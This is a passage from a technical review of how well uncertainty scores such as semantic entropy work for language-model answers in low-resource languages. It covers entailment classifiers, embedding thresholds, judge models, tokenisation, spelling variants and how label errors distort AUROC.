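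Translate-train did better, with an average of 49%, even though the translation systems were poor. But a model trained the same way and given only the second sentence of each pair still scored 44%, because the people who wrote the sentences left clues in them, such as using "never" in contradictions. The 49% may therefore overstate how well the classifier compares two texts, which is the only thing semantic entropy uses it for.

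Bad translations probably don't explain the low scores, at least in Bribri, a language of Costa Rica. A person who labelled 450 Bribri pairs matched the original label 76% of the time, compared with 82% for the English versions and 72% for the Spanish.

### Why a modest loss of accuracy matters

The two-way test accepts two equivalent answers only if the classifier detects entailment in both directions. If the classifier detects a true entailment with probability $r$, and its errors in the two directions are independent, the test accepts an equivalent pair with probability $r^2$. This is 0.81 when $r$ is 0.9 and 0.49 when $r$ is 0.7.

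Errors are often not independent. If the classifier doesn't know a word in one of the answers, it may fail in both directions. With a correlation of $\rho$ between success in one direction and success in the other, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{accept}) = r^2 + \rho\, r(1-r)$$

When $r$ is 0.7, a correlation of 0.5 raises the probability from 0.49 to about 0.60. With perfect correlation, the probability is 0.70, because the classifier gets either both directions right or both wrong.

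Correlation also arises when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose the classifier recognises every entailment in half of the pairs and only 40% in the other half. The average is still 70%, but the classifier accepts 58% of equivalent pairs.

The correlation can also be negative. A classifier might treat any extra words as new information, and so reject the entailment from a shorter answer to a longer one but accept the reverse. If $r$ is 0.7, then in the worst case the classifier accepts only 40% of equivalent pairs in both directions.

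If the classifier's errors in the two directions are positively correlated, the two-way test makes fewer wrong splits but more wrong merges. Suppose the classifier predicts an entailment that isn't there 20% of the time in each direction. The two-way test then merges 4% of the pairs it should keep apart if the errors are independent, and 20% if they are perfectly correlated.

These errors add up over a set of samples. If ten answers share a meaning but are all worded differently, the program compares the other nine with the first, and all nine comparisons must succeed for the answers to form one group. If the comparisons are independent, this happens 15% of the time with an acceptance rate of 0.81, and 0.2% of the time with a rate of 0.49. Even when $r$ is 0.99, which gives an acceptance rate of 0.98, it happens only 83% of the time. Otherwise, the program wrongly splits the answers. In practice,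 short answers often repeat the same string, which is much easier to match, so wrong splits will usually be less common.

The accuracies in the previous section cannot be used directly as $r$, because they average over all three labels. A classifier with an accuracy of 70% might recognise 90% of entailments and 60% of the other pairs, or 50% of entailments and 80% of the others. If its errors were independent, it would accept 81% of equivalent pairs in the first case and 25% in the second. Anyone choosing a classifier for a new language should therefore check its accuracy on entailment pairs alone and how often it labels other pairs as entailments.

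### Trained on sentences, used on short answers

In XNLI, the first sentence of a pair averages between 17 and 28 tokens, depending on the language, and the second between 8 and 14. A sampled answer may be much shorter, such as "Paris" or "1989". Putting the question before the answer gives the classifier the missing context, but a question followed by a name still isn't much like the sentences it was trained on.

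Short answers also lack some of the clues that help classifiers with full sentences. Conneau and colleagues found that in every XNLI language, a translation of "no", "not" or "never" was one of the two words that most strongly signalled a contradiction. "Paris" and "Lyon" contradict each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?", but neither contains such a word. The classifier has to recognise that these are different cities and that the question has only one correct answer.

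Recognizing that two names or dates match can require factual knowledge. One answer may abbreviate a name that the other gives in full, or the two may write a foreign name differently. An Amharic answer might date the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1982, the correct year in the Ethiopian calendar, and the classifier would have to convert the year to match it with 1989. Tests made by translating English sentences are unlikely to include such cases. Conneau and colleagues, who created XNLI, note that it doesn't capture cultural differences between languages.

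Benchmark accuracy could overstate or understate accuracy on short answers. Two identical names are easier to match than two long sentences, but two different names for the same thing may be harder.

### Checking biographies in 19 languages

Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested entailment classifiers on text written by a language model in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation* (2024). They asked BLOOMZ-mt, an open multilingual model, for biographies of 500 people in 19 languages, with five samples for each prompt. Their classifier was the large version of XLM-R, trained on XNLI pairs in the nine languages that XNLI shares with the biographies. It averaged 85% on validation pairs in those languages.

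They used the classifier to compare each biography with the person's Wikipedia article and, separately, with the other samples, much as SelfCheckGPT does. They then labelled 111 sentences and 102 single facts by hand, in English and Chinese only, recording how many of the facts Wikipedia supported.

| Comparison | Correlation with human labels, sentences | Correlation with human labels, single facts |
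|---|---|---|
| Entailment, against Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Entailment, against other samples | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Shared words (ROUGE-1), against Wikipedia | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Entailment agreed with people better than word overlap did, and comparing samples with each other worked less well than using Wikipedia. Results were worse for single facts than for sentences, although the facts were much shorter, averaging 10 words rather than 46. The gap is clearer in the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores picked out fully supported text. For entailment against Wikipedia, this was 65 on sentences, compared with 11 for random scores, and 68 on single facts, compared with 52. The advantage over chance therefore fell from 54 points to 16. Since an answer to a factual question is usually a single fact, this suggests that entailment may be less reliable for short answers,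 though the samples were small.

Kang and colleagues had no native speakers to label text in lower-resource languages, so they based their finding that the method fails in those languages on a different test. They measured whether comparing a text with other samples gave similar results to comparing it with Wikipedia. The correlation between the two entailment scores was 0.55 in English, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.52 in French, but 0.16 in Russian, 0.09 in Finnish and 0.05 in Korean.

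The classifier may not be the main reason for those low figures. BLOOMZ-mt could barely write some of the languages. Its Korean biographies averaged 2 tokens and its Russian ones 10, compared with 78 in English. Kang and colleagues removed text in the wrong language, which left fewer than 100 usable examples for some languages, including Finnish. They also class Russian and Korean as low-resource, although both have plenty of text online. The classifier's training data included entailment pairs in Russian but not in Indonesian, yet the correlation was higher in Indonesian, at 0.28. The experiment shows that agreement between samples is not very informative when a model writes a language badly, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would judge fluent answers in those languages.

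Later work has added many more languages, but mostly with translated sentence pairs, as in AfriXNLI. The experiments in this section still don't include the case that matters most for semantic entropy, which is pairs of short sampled answers in a low-resource language, judged by a speaker of that language for whether they mean the same thing.

### Embeddings and a fixed threshold

LaBSE is a multilingual embedding model that places translations of a sentence close together. With such a model, a program can group two answers if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above a threshold. The similarity is the same in either order, so this takes one comparison instead of the two that entailment needs, and accuracy isn't reduced by requiring two correct judgments.

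Choosing the threshold is the difficult part. The table shows four hypothetical languages, all with a threshold of 0.75. In each, similarities follow a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Language | Average similarity, same meaning | Average similarity, different meaning | Same-meaning pairs accepted | Different-meaning pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.85 | 0.65 | 98% | 2% |
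| A | 0.75 | 0.55 | 50% | under 1% |
| B | 0.95 | 0.75 | nearly 100% | 50% |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 84% | 16% |

In language A, the English similarity threshold separates half of the answer pairs that have the same meaning, while in language B it groups together half of the pairs that have different meanings. The embeddings distinguish the two kinds of pair as well in A and B as they do in English, so changing the threshold to 0.65 for A and 0.85 for B would solve both problems. In language C, the similarity scores of the two kinds of pair overlap more, so no threshold can work as well as in English.

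It is less clear how far real thresholds shift from language to language. In *Claim2Vec*, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) tested 14 embedding models by grouping claims that fact-checkers had collected in dozens of languages. In one example, BGE-M3, a leading model, split a single group of claims into three, partly because of differences in wording ("heart attack" or "heart poison") and partly because some claims were in Serbo-Croatian and others in English or Spanish. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga chose a separate threshold for each data set because typical distances can vary between data sets, but they did not compare the best thresholds for individual languages.

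LaBSE was not among the best models in this test. On the largest data set, with 42,400 claims in 64 languages, it scored 0.51 for how well its groups matched the correct ones, compared with 0.61 for BGE-M3 (1 is a perfect match, and random grouping gives about 0). Training BGE-M3 further on 28,000 pairs of matching claims raised its score only slightly, to 0.63. On a small, harder data set, the same training raised it more, from 0.64 to 0.76. These claims are longer than most answers, and many groups mix languages, so the scores may not apply to grouping ten short answers in one language.

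Researchers usually set a threshold using labelled pairs. Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, picked the values that best separated matching from non-matching articles in their validation data. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga did this step without labels, by trying a range of thresholds and keeping the one that gave the most compact and clearly separated groups. This could help in languages without labelled data, but it would have to use answers to many questions at once, because there are no separate groups to find if all ten answers to a question have the same meaning.

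A new threshold also can't make up for an embedding model that works poorly in a language. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini embedding model scores 81 in Amharic, 72 in Yoruba and 67 in Oromo on a task based on AfriXNLI.

### Language models as judges

When prompted to judge entailment on AfriXNLI, GPT-4o was about as accurate as the best classifier, but its accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Across the five prompts that Adelani and colleagues tried, its accuracy ranged from 50% to 64% averaged over the African languages, and from 69% to 89% in English. A prompt tested only in English may therefore not be the best one in other languages.

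The open models of the time were much weaker. With their best prompts, Gemma 2 27B averaged 43% and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 38%. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised these averages by 13 and 11 points, respectively. GPT-4o did not improve with examples.

Larger models don't always beat small classifiers in better-resourced languages either. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) asked each system to identify which of two paraphrases of a sentence contained an error, such as a changed name, number or date. In English, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90 for an entailment classifier and between 0.69 and 0.94 for Llama 3 70B, depending on the prompt. In Swedish, the classifier beat every language model with every prompt. For errors in translations between English and French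 or German, a language model scored highest in three of the four directions. Each test set had only about 100 examples.

Newer models seem to be considerably better. In *AfrIFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. It scored 98% in English and averaged 82% across ten African languages, ranging from 71% in Swahili to 90% in Amharic. Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model, scored 83% in English and 52% in the African languages. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on AfriXNLI, because fact-checking is a different task. Swahili's low score is odd, since it has more online text than the other nine languages. The data for each language may differ in difficulty, or the amount of text may matter less for models as large as GPT-5.2.

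One could also show a language model the question and both answers and ask whether the answers mean the same thing, rather than have it judge entailment in each direction separately. This would halve the number of calls and avoid needing two correct judgements for every pair. Before relying on this in a new language, it would be worth having a speaker label a few hundred pairs of sampled answers, to choose the prompt and to measure how often the model separates answers that mean the same thing or groups answers that don't.

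## How do tokenisation, spelling and the language of the answer affect the raw signals?

Uncertainty scores can go wrong before any classifier compares two answers. Token probabilities depend on how many pieces the tokeniser splits a word into. Samples with the same meaning can also differ in spelling, or even in language.

### Why some languages need more tokens

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. The training program starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large collection of text. Common strings end up as one token, while rare ones stay in pieces, sometimes down to single bytes. A character in a script such as Khmer takes three bytes, compared with one for a Latin letter, so it can break into more pieces.

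*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted tokens in 2,009 English sentences and their translations into languages of India. The table shows how many tokens each language needs per English token. Sarvam-30B is a model built for Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
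| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

African languages show similar differences. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted 1.22 tokens per word in English, 1.64 in Hausa, 2.26 in Yoruba and 8.97 in Amharic with GPT-5's tokeniser. Gemma 4's tokeniser uses 3.04 tokens per Amharic word, so the same Amharic answer can contain about three times as many tokens in GPT-5 as in Gemma 4.

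More tokens per word do not necessarily mean that a model knows a language less well. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 of its comparisons across ten models and five subjects. However, only 24 of these results were statistically significant, and languages with more tokens per word also tend to have less training text. Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between tokens per word and GPT-4o's accuracy across 15 African languages. GPT-4o averaged 59% on three tests in Amharic, which needs over seven times as many tokens per word as English, but only 37% in Wolof, which needs one and a half times as many. An uncertainty score that changes with the number of tokens may therefore reflect the tokeniser more than the answer.

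### What length normalisation repairs

Suppose a model gives every token of a name a probability of 0.9. The name's probability is 0.81 if it has two tokens and 0.48 if it has seven. A cut-off of 0.6 would accept the first and reject the second. The geometric mean of the token probabilities removes this difference, because it is 0.9 in both cases.

But models are rarely equally unsure about every token. The first piece of a name often determines which name it is, so the remaining pieces are easy to predict. The table compares the two situations.

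| Where the doubt lies | Tokens | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 2 | 0.9 each | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Every token | 7 | 0.9 each | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| First token only | 2 | 0.5, then 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| First token only | 7 | 0.5, then 0.99 six times | 0.47 | 0.90 |

In the last two rows, the model is equally unsure which name is right. The product is almost the same for both, but the geometric mean is much higher for the seven-token name because it averages the one uncertain token with six easy ones. Length normalisation therefore fixes the first problem but can hide uncertainty about the token that matters. The probability of the least likely token would be 0.5 in both rows, but this score is also affected by length, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an unlikely token.

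This dilution can be severe. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested GPT-2, an English-only model, on four languages, and its perplexity was best in Russian. Yet when it had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, it scored 97% in English and 43% in Russian, which is below chance. BLOOM, a multilingual model with little Russian in its training data, also had its best perplexity in Russian. The tokenisers had cut Russian into so many pieces that the average piece was easy to predict. These perplexities measure how well a model predicts a given text, not how sure it is of its own answer, but perplexity used as an uncertainty score averages over pieces in the same way.

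Dividing by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens doesn't solve the problem. *Apples to Apples?* also compared small models, each trained on one of ten languages, using translations of the same texts. Chinese scored worst both per character and per byte, because it needs fewer of each to express the same content. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that language accounted for nearly all the variation in bits per byte, so the tokeniser's effect was visible only within a single language.

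Only the total negative log probability of sentences with the same meaning was reliable. It had no significant correlation with the number of tokens, while perplexity had a correlation of −0.93. But this holds only for averages over many translated sentences. In *Apples to Apples?*, rankings became stable at around 500 sentences. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a Spanish sentence has a perplexity of 20 and two English versions of it have perplexities of 22 and 18, so which language has the lower perplexity depends on the wording. An uncertainty score has to work on a single answer, and the model's answers in two languages may not be translations of each other.

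Length normalisation can also overcorrect within a single language. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that longer outputs from Llama 3.1 8B looked more uncertain when they used the probability of the whole sequence, but less uncertain when they used perplexity or average token entropy. In machine translation, quality hardly depended on length, so neither trend was useful. Their correction fits a straight line to the scores and subtracts it:

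$$u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - (\alpha\,|y| + \beta)$$

Here $u(y)$ is the uncertainty score of answer $y$, $|y|$ is its length, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the slope and offset of the line. Fitting the line requires only answers and their scores, not correctness labels, so one could fit a separate line for each language. Vashurin and colleagues tested this method only on English output: translations into English, summaries and maths answers. In maths, longer answers really were wrong more often, but preserving that trend requires correctness labels.

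Answer length can also distort the evaluation of a score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that if both the uncertainty scores and the correctness labels depend on length, ranking uncertainty methods by AUROC becomes unreliable. Of the seven labelling methods tested, judge models depended on length the least.

Discrete semantic entropy doesn't use token probabilities, but it can still be less reliable if researchers limit all answers to the same number of tokens. With GPT-5's tokeniser, 64 tokens are enough for about 52 English words but only 7 Amharic ones.

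### One name, several spellings

Languages that spell foreign names by sound often have more than one accepted spelling. Hindi writers, for example, spell Shakespeare as both शेक्सपियर and शेक्सपीयर, with a short or a long "i". Suppose ten sampled answers all name Shakespeare but use three spellings, five, three and two times. If the program counts each spelling as a different answer, the entropy is 1.03 instead of 0.

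A good entailment classifier or embedding model may treat the spellings as equivalent. This doesn't help scores that use the probability of a single answer, because the language model still splits the probability between the spellings.

Splitting names into many tokens can also create more variants, because each token is a separate random draw. If each draw has a 2% chance of producing an odd token, a two-token name has a 4% chance of containing at least one, and a seven-token name has a 13% chance.

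A computer can store an accented Yoruba letter as one character or as a plain letter followed by an accent mark. The two look identical on screen, but string matching treats them as different, and a tokeniser may split them differently. Unicode normalisation fixes this by converting text to a single standard form. Matching real spelling variants requires further steps, such as using a list of alternative names or converting names to their approximate pronunciation. If the conversion is too coarse, it will merge different names.

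A model may also switch between scripts, such as Devanagari and Latin letters for Hindi, which changes the number of tokens as well as the string. Arimbur and colleagues compared the same Hindi text in both scripts and found that the Latin version took 60% fewer tokens than the Devanagari one with GPT-4's tokeniser, but 23% more with Sarvam-30B's.

Spelling variants can also make a score look better than it is. If the reference answer contains only one spelling, string matching marks the others wrong. A question whose answer has many spellings then has high entropy and more answers wrongly marked as errors, so AUROC rises even though the score reflects only differences in spelling.

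### Samples in two languages

A model may answer a Bengali question in Bengali on some runs and in English on others. If seven samples are "ঢাকা" and three are "Dhaka", they all name the same city, but a program that can't match them computes an entropy of 0.61. Switching languages also raises token entropy. If the model gives Bengali words a total probability of 0.7 at the first step and English words 0.3, the entropy at that step is at least 0.61, even if every answer it could give names the same city.

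The simplest remedy is to specify the answer's language in the prompt and then check the language of each sample. A multilingual comparison tool could also match answers across languages, but it must still detect differences in meaning.

Disagreement between languages is sometimes real. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) found in *1+1>2* that models often answered a question correctly in English or Chinese but not both. On one set of questions, GPT-4 was right 67% of the time in English and 48% in Chinese. If the Bengali samples give one year and the English samples another, at least one group is wrong, and removing the English answers would hide this. Switching to English might also be a sign that the model is less sure in the user's language. It is therefore worth recording each sample's language before deciding which samples to compare.

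### Entropy across Turkic languages

Average entropy is a poor guide to how well a model knows a language if the tokeniser affects it so much. Galyukshev and Alimova (2026), in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, tested whether the variation in entropy between questions is a better guide. They reasoned that a model's confidence should be similar on most questions in a language it knows well, but vary widely in a language it barely knows.

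They tested 11 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 14 combinations of language and script. Twelve of these were Turkic, such as Kazakh in Cyrillic and Latin letters, and the other two were English and Russian. Each model answered each question in one sentence, always choosing the most probable token. They averaged the entropy over the tokens of each answer. They then calculated the mean and standard deviation of these averages over all questions in a language, and compared both with the model's accuracy.

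Across all 154 model-language pairs, the standard deviation correlated with accuracy at −0.54 and the mean at −0.49. The standard deviation also correlated more strongly within each of the five model families, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemma 3 (0.66 against 0.32, ignoring the sign). When four other single-pass measures were included, the standard deviation beat the mean in 21 of 25 comparisons. Many of these measures are closely related, so this is weaker evidence than 25 independent tests would be.

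One possible reason is that adding the same amount to every question's entropy raises the mean but doesn't change the standard deviation. However, the tokeniser can still affect the standard deviation in other ways. For example, if extra tokens halve the entropy of every answer, they also halve the standard deviation.

The pattern did not hold for measures based on ten sampled answers, where the standard deviation beat the mean in only 4 of 20 comparisons. Galyukshev and Alimova suggest that sampling averages out the differences between questions. But these measures compared answers by the words they shared, which is a poor test of meaning in Turkic languages. In Azerbaijani, "Bakı" is Baku and "Bakıda" is "in Baku", so two answers that name the same city may have no word in common. The experiment doesn't show whether the pattern would hold if answers were grouped by meaning. Sampling can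 still be informative, since the mean of one sampling measure had a correlation of −0.55 with accuracy, about as strong as that of any other measure in the study.

Entropy also added little to their final method for predicting accuracy in a new language. The method combined the variation in entropy with a tokeniser statistic and the model's accuracy in English and Russian. It explained 75% of the variation in accuracy, and 73% without entropy. When they predicted accuracy for a new model instead, leaving entropy out raised this figure from 55% to 67%.

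The accuracy test used four-option multiple-choice questions, so it didn't measure whether the free-form answers were right. It also marked replies wrong if the program couldn't read them. This happened to over 60% of Gemma 2's replies in Tatar, where its accuracy was 10%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

More importantly, the method predicts how proficient a model is in a language, not whether a particular answer is wrong. It gives every answer in a language the same value, so its AUROC as an uncertainty score would be 0.5 within that language. The method could still help someone decide which languages to test first.

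### Choosing a language by entropy

A model could answer a question in two languages and keep the answer with the lower entropy, but this assumes that entropies are comparable between languages. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tried a more flexible method, calculating the entropy and perplexity of each question and of Llama 2 7B's response in English and Chinese, then training classifiers to choose the better language from these numbers. The classifiers were at most 60% accurate, which Huang and colleagues describe as no better than guessing.

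Even that may be too favourable. The training question set had 8,253 questions specific to English and 3,716 specific to Chinese, so if these were the only two options, always choosing English would be right 69% of the time. The labels also recorded which language a question's subject belonged to, rather than the language in which the model answered it correctly, so they may account for some of the failure.

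Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the model's overconfidence. Differences in tokenisation may have contributed, but they probably don't explain all of it. If Chinese entropies were always lower by the same amount, a classifier could learn to correct for it. The result comes from one older model and two languages with plenty of text, but it does not support treating an entropy of 0.8 in one language as safer than 1.0 in another.

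One option is to compare each answer only with others in the same language, for example by flagging the most uncertain tenth. This needs no labels, but it flags the same share of answers in every language, even if the model is wrong 10% of the time in English and 50% of the time in Amharic.

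## How can one tell whether an uncertainty score works in a given language?

The usual test is to compute the score's AUROC on a set of answers in that language. But string matching and judge models, which normally supply the correctness labels, make more mistakes in some languages than in others. A low AUROC in Telugu could mean the score works badly, or just that many correct answers were mislabeled as wrong. A high AUROC can also be misleading if the labels and the score contain the same errors.

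### How often labels are wrong

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) warns that exact matching can be a poor measure in languages with many word forms or no standard spelling. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in Telugu. Four models each answered 100 quiz questions, and five native speakers rated the 400 answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how well automatic measures correlated with the average human rating.

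| Measure | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.37 |
| Shared words (F1) | 0.49 |
| Embedding similarity (BLASER 2.0) | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B as judge | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B as judge | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B as judge | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.86 |

Exact match did badly even though the reference answers average only 2.4 words. In one case, the reference gave a date as "March twenty-three" and the model wrote "March 23". Datta and colleagues' rule, which looks for the reference string inside the answer, would also mark this answer wrong. Gemma 3 12B also misjudged it, giving it the lowest rating. Gemini's lead may be slightly overstated, because Akkiraju and colleagues refined the judge's prompt to agree with human ratings.

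String matching sometimes looks much better when whole systems are compared. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, string-overlap measures had correlations above 0.85 with human judgments of systems, probably because many answers were names. For individual answers, judge models did better, with correlations of around 0.6 to 0.8. Labelling mistakes that cancel out in a system's average can still affect AUROC, because it is calculated from the labels of individual answers.

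Judge models sometimes reject correct answers. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on the same material in up to 18 languages per task and 25 overall. The judges saw only reference answers, so every "incorrect" verdict was a mistake. On questions about a passage, GPT-4o rejected 8% of the answers and Llama 3.3 70B rejected 21%. On maths problems, they rejected 15% and 36%.

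Fu and Liu instead emphasise that verdicts on the same item in different languages had an average Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.3. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But it can be low even for a judge that rarely errs. GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the passage answers and still had a kappa of 0.14, because chance alone produces high agreement when nearly every verdict is "correct". The rejection rates are more useful here, although they don't show how often a judge accepts a wrong answer.

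Few researchers check their language-model judges in the languages where mistakes are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with people or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. In three, researchers used judges in low-resource languages with no such check.

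Judges can also err in different directions. The review cites evidence that GPT-4 gave overly high scores, especially in lower-resource languages, while Gemini was slightly stricter than the Telugu raters. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that judges' agreement with people, usually above 85%, was noticeably lower in Igbo, even on the simpler question of whether a model had complied with or refused a request for misinformation.

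### What random label errors do to AUROC

Suppose that a share $a$ of the answers labelled right are really wrong, and a share $b$ of the answers labelled wrong are really right. Also suppose that these mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. For a random pair of answers, one with each label, there are four cases, where $A$ is the true AUROC:

| Answer labelled wrong | Answer labelled right | Probability of this case | Chance that the first scores higher |
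|---|---|---|---|
| really wrong | really right | $(1-b)(1-a)$ | $A$ |
| really right | really wrong | $ba$ | $1-A$ |
| really wrong | really wrong | $(1-b)a$ | 1/2 |
| really right | really right | $b(1-a)$ | 1/2 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

$$A_{\text{observed}} = (1-a-b)\,A + \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that random label errors pull the measured AUROC toward 0.5. If the true AUROC is 0.80, the measured value falls to 0.77 when 5% of the answers labelled correct and 5% of those labelled incorrect are mislabelled, and to 0.73 when 12% of each are. A score that works equally well in two languages can therefore look worse in the one with more label errors.

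The order of different scores within one language should stay the same, given enough data, because the formula pulls all of them towards 0.5 in the same proportion. Comparisons between languages have no such protection, even if the judge is equally good in both. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones in every language, and the true AUROC is always 0.80:

| Model's true accuracy | $a$ | $b$ | Observed AUROC |
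|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.74 |
| 20% | 31% | 3% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 0.65 |

When the model gets only 10% of questions right, half of the answers labelled right are wrong answers that the judge accepted. AUROC then falls even though neither the judge nor the score has become worse. The same happens when nearly all answers are right, since most of those labelled wrong may then be right answers that the judge rejected.

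If people check a sample of the labels, one can estimate $a$ and $b$ and solve the formula for $A$. This correction is only as accurate as the estimates. For example, if they find 12 mistakes among 100 answers with each label, the true error rates could plausibly be 6% or 18%. An observed AUROC of 0.73 would correspond to a true value of 0.76 if both rates are 6%, or 0.86 if both are 18%.

Label errors also distort calibration. Suppose 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. A judge with the error rates above would label only 74% of the answers at that confidence as right, so a perfectly calibrated score would look overconfident by 6 percentage points.

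### When the label and the score make the same mistake

Random labelling errors usually make a good score look worse, but labelling errors that correlate with the score can make a useless one look good. For example, if a test set has 100 long and 100 short answers, and half of each group is right, a score that simply gives long answers higher uncertainty has a true AUROC of 0.5. If string matching wrongly rejects 25 of the long right answers because of their extra words, long answers make up 60% of the answers labelled wrong and 33% of those labelled right, and the AUROC rises to 0.63.

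Santilli and colleagues observed this effect in English. Answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score when the labels came from string overlap or embeddings, but it ranked last when they came from judge models. Of the labelling methods, judge models agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers.

The choice of correctness labels can greatly change an uncertainty score's measured performance. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the perplexity of a Mistral model's answers to English search questions had an AUROC of 0.85 when the labels came from ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and 0.58 when they came from GPT-4o mini. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73. For a Llama model on trivia questions, the same change of labels raised the AUROC of perplexity from 0.73 to 0.79. People then rated 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two labels disagreed.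 They confirmed 74% of the errors marked by GPT-4o mini, but only 40% of those marked by ROUGE.

This also lets researchers choose labels that favour their own method. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) did so deliberately as a test in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. Perplexity was among the three best methods on 44% of their English question sets when they used whichever labelling method suited it best, compared with 13% when they averaged labels over several judges. They recommend computing AUROC separately with each of several judges and averaging the results, and found that using four judges roughly halved the random variation in the estimate. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the judges make, such as failing to recognise the same spelling variant.

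Outside English, a weak comparison tool can inflate AUROC just as spelling variants do. If the same entailment classifier groups the sampled answers and checks the main answer against the reference, any Amharic paraphrases it misses will raise the entropy and cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Labeling correctness with a different tool helps only if that tool doesn't miss the same paraphrases.

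Santilli and colleagues similarly warn about using one language model both to judge answers and to compute uncertainty. They also point out that rare words could both make the model less certain and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. Checking for a correlation with length is therefore not enough.

### Separating the languages of the question, answer and check

Even with good labels, "AUROC in Hindi" can mean several things. For example, when a model checks its own answer with P(True), the question, the answer and the instruction to check it can each be in a different language. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) varied all three separately, using English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi.

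The study tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of 960 questions each. LSQA asks about the history, geography and culture associated with particular languages, MMMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA has trivia. Each model answered every question in all 36 combinations of question language and requested answer language, for about a million answers in total. The model then checked each of its answers six times, with the instruction in a different language each time. Because the answer stayed the same, the language of the instruction could change the model's confidence in the answer but not the answer's accuracy.

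The table shows the averages and how the judge model M-Prometheus-14B compared with human reviewers on 972 sampled answers. The last column is the share of answers the judge marked right minus the share the reviewers marked right, in percentage points.

| Question set | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Judge agrees with reviewers | Judge minus reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSQA | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 82% | −6 |
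| MMMLU | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 69% | +28 |
| TriviaQA | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 90% | −8 |

On MMMLU, the judge marked 66% of the sampled answers right, while the reviewers marked 38% right. Yeom and colleagues therefore replaced the judge there with a program that compares the chosen letter with the answer key. The program and the reviewers identified the same chosen option 98% of the time. With the program's labels, accuracy was 0.198 higher for English questions than for Hindi ones (95% interval 0.182 to 0.213), whereas the judge's labels would have given a gap of 0.038.

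Equal leniency across languages doesn't explain such a large change. The judge accepted about 47% of the MMMLU answers that reviewers marked wrong. At that rate in every language, the gap would have roughly halved, to about 0.10, so the judge was probably more lenient on Hindi questions than on English ones. The 0.198 gap isn't purely a difference in the models' ability either. Reviewers found serious defects in 2 of the 24 English questions they checked, but in as many as 10 of 24 in Chinese and Hindi, usually because translation had garbled the answer options. Yeom and colleagues treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of the question's language.

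The judge was too strict on free-text answers, and how much too strict again depended on the language. On LSQA, it marked the same share of answers correct as the reviewers did when the requested language was English or Korean, but its share was 11 percentage points lower for Chinese and 14 points lower for Hindi. Each figure is uncertain by about 10 points because there were only about 50 answers per language. The judge was also strictest with Qwen2.5-14B, the model it was built from, so a judge does not always favour answers from a related model.

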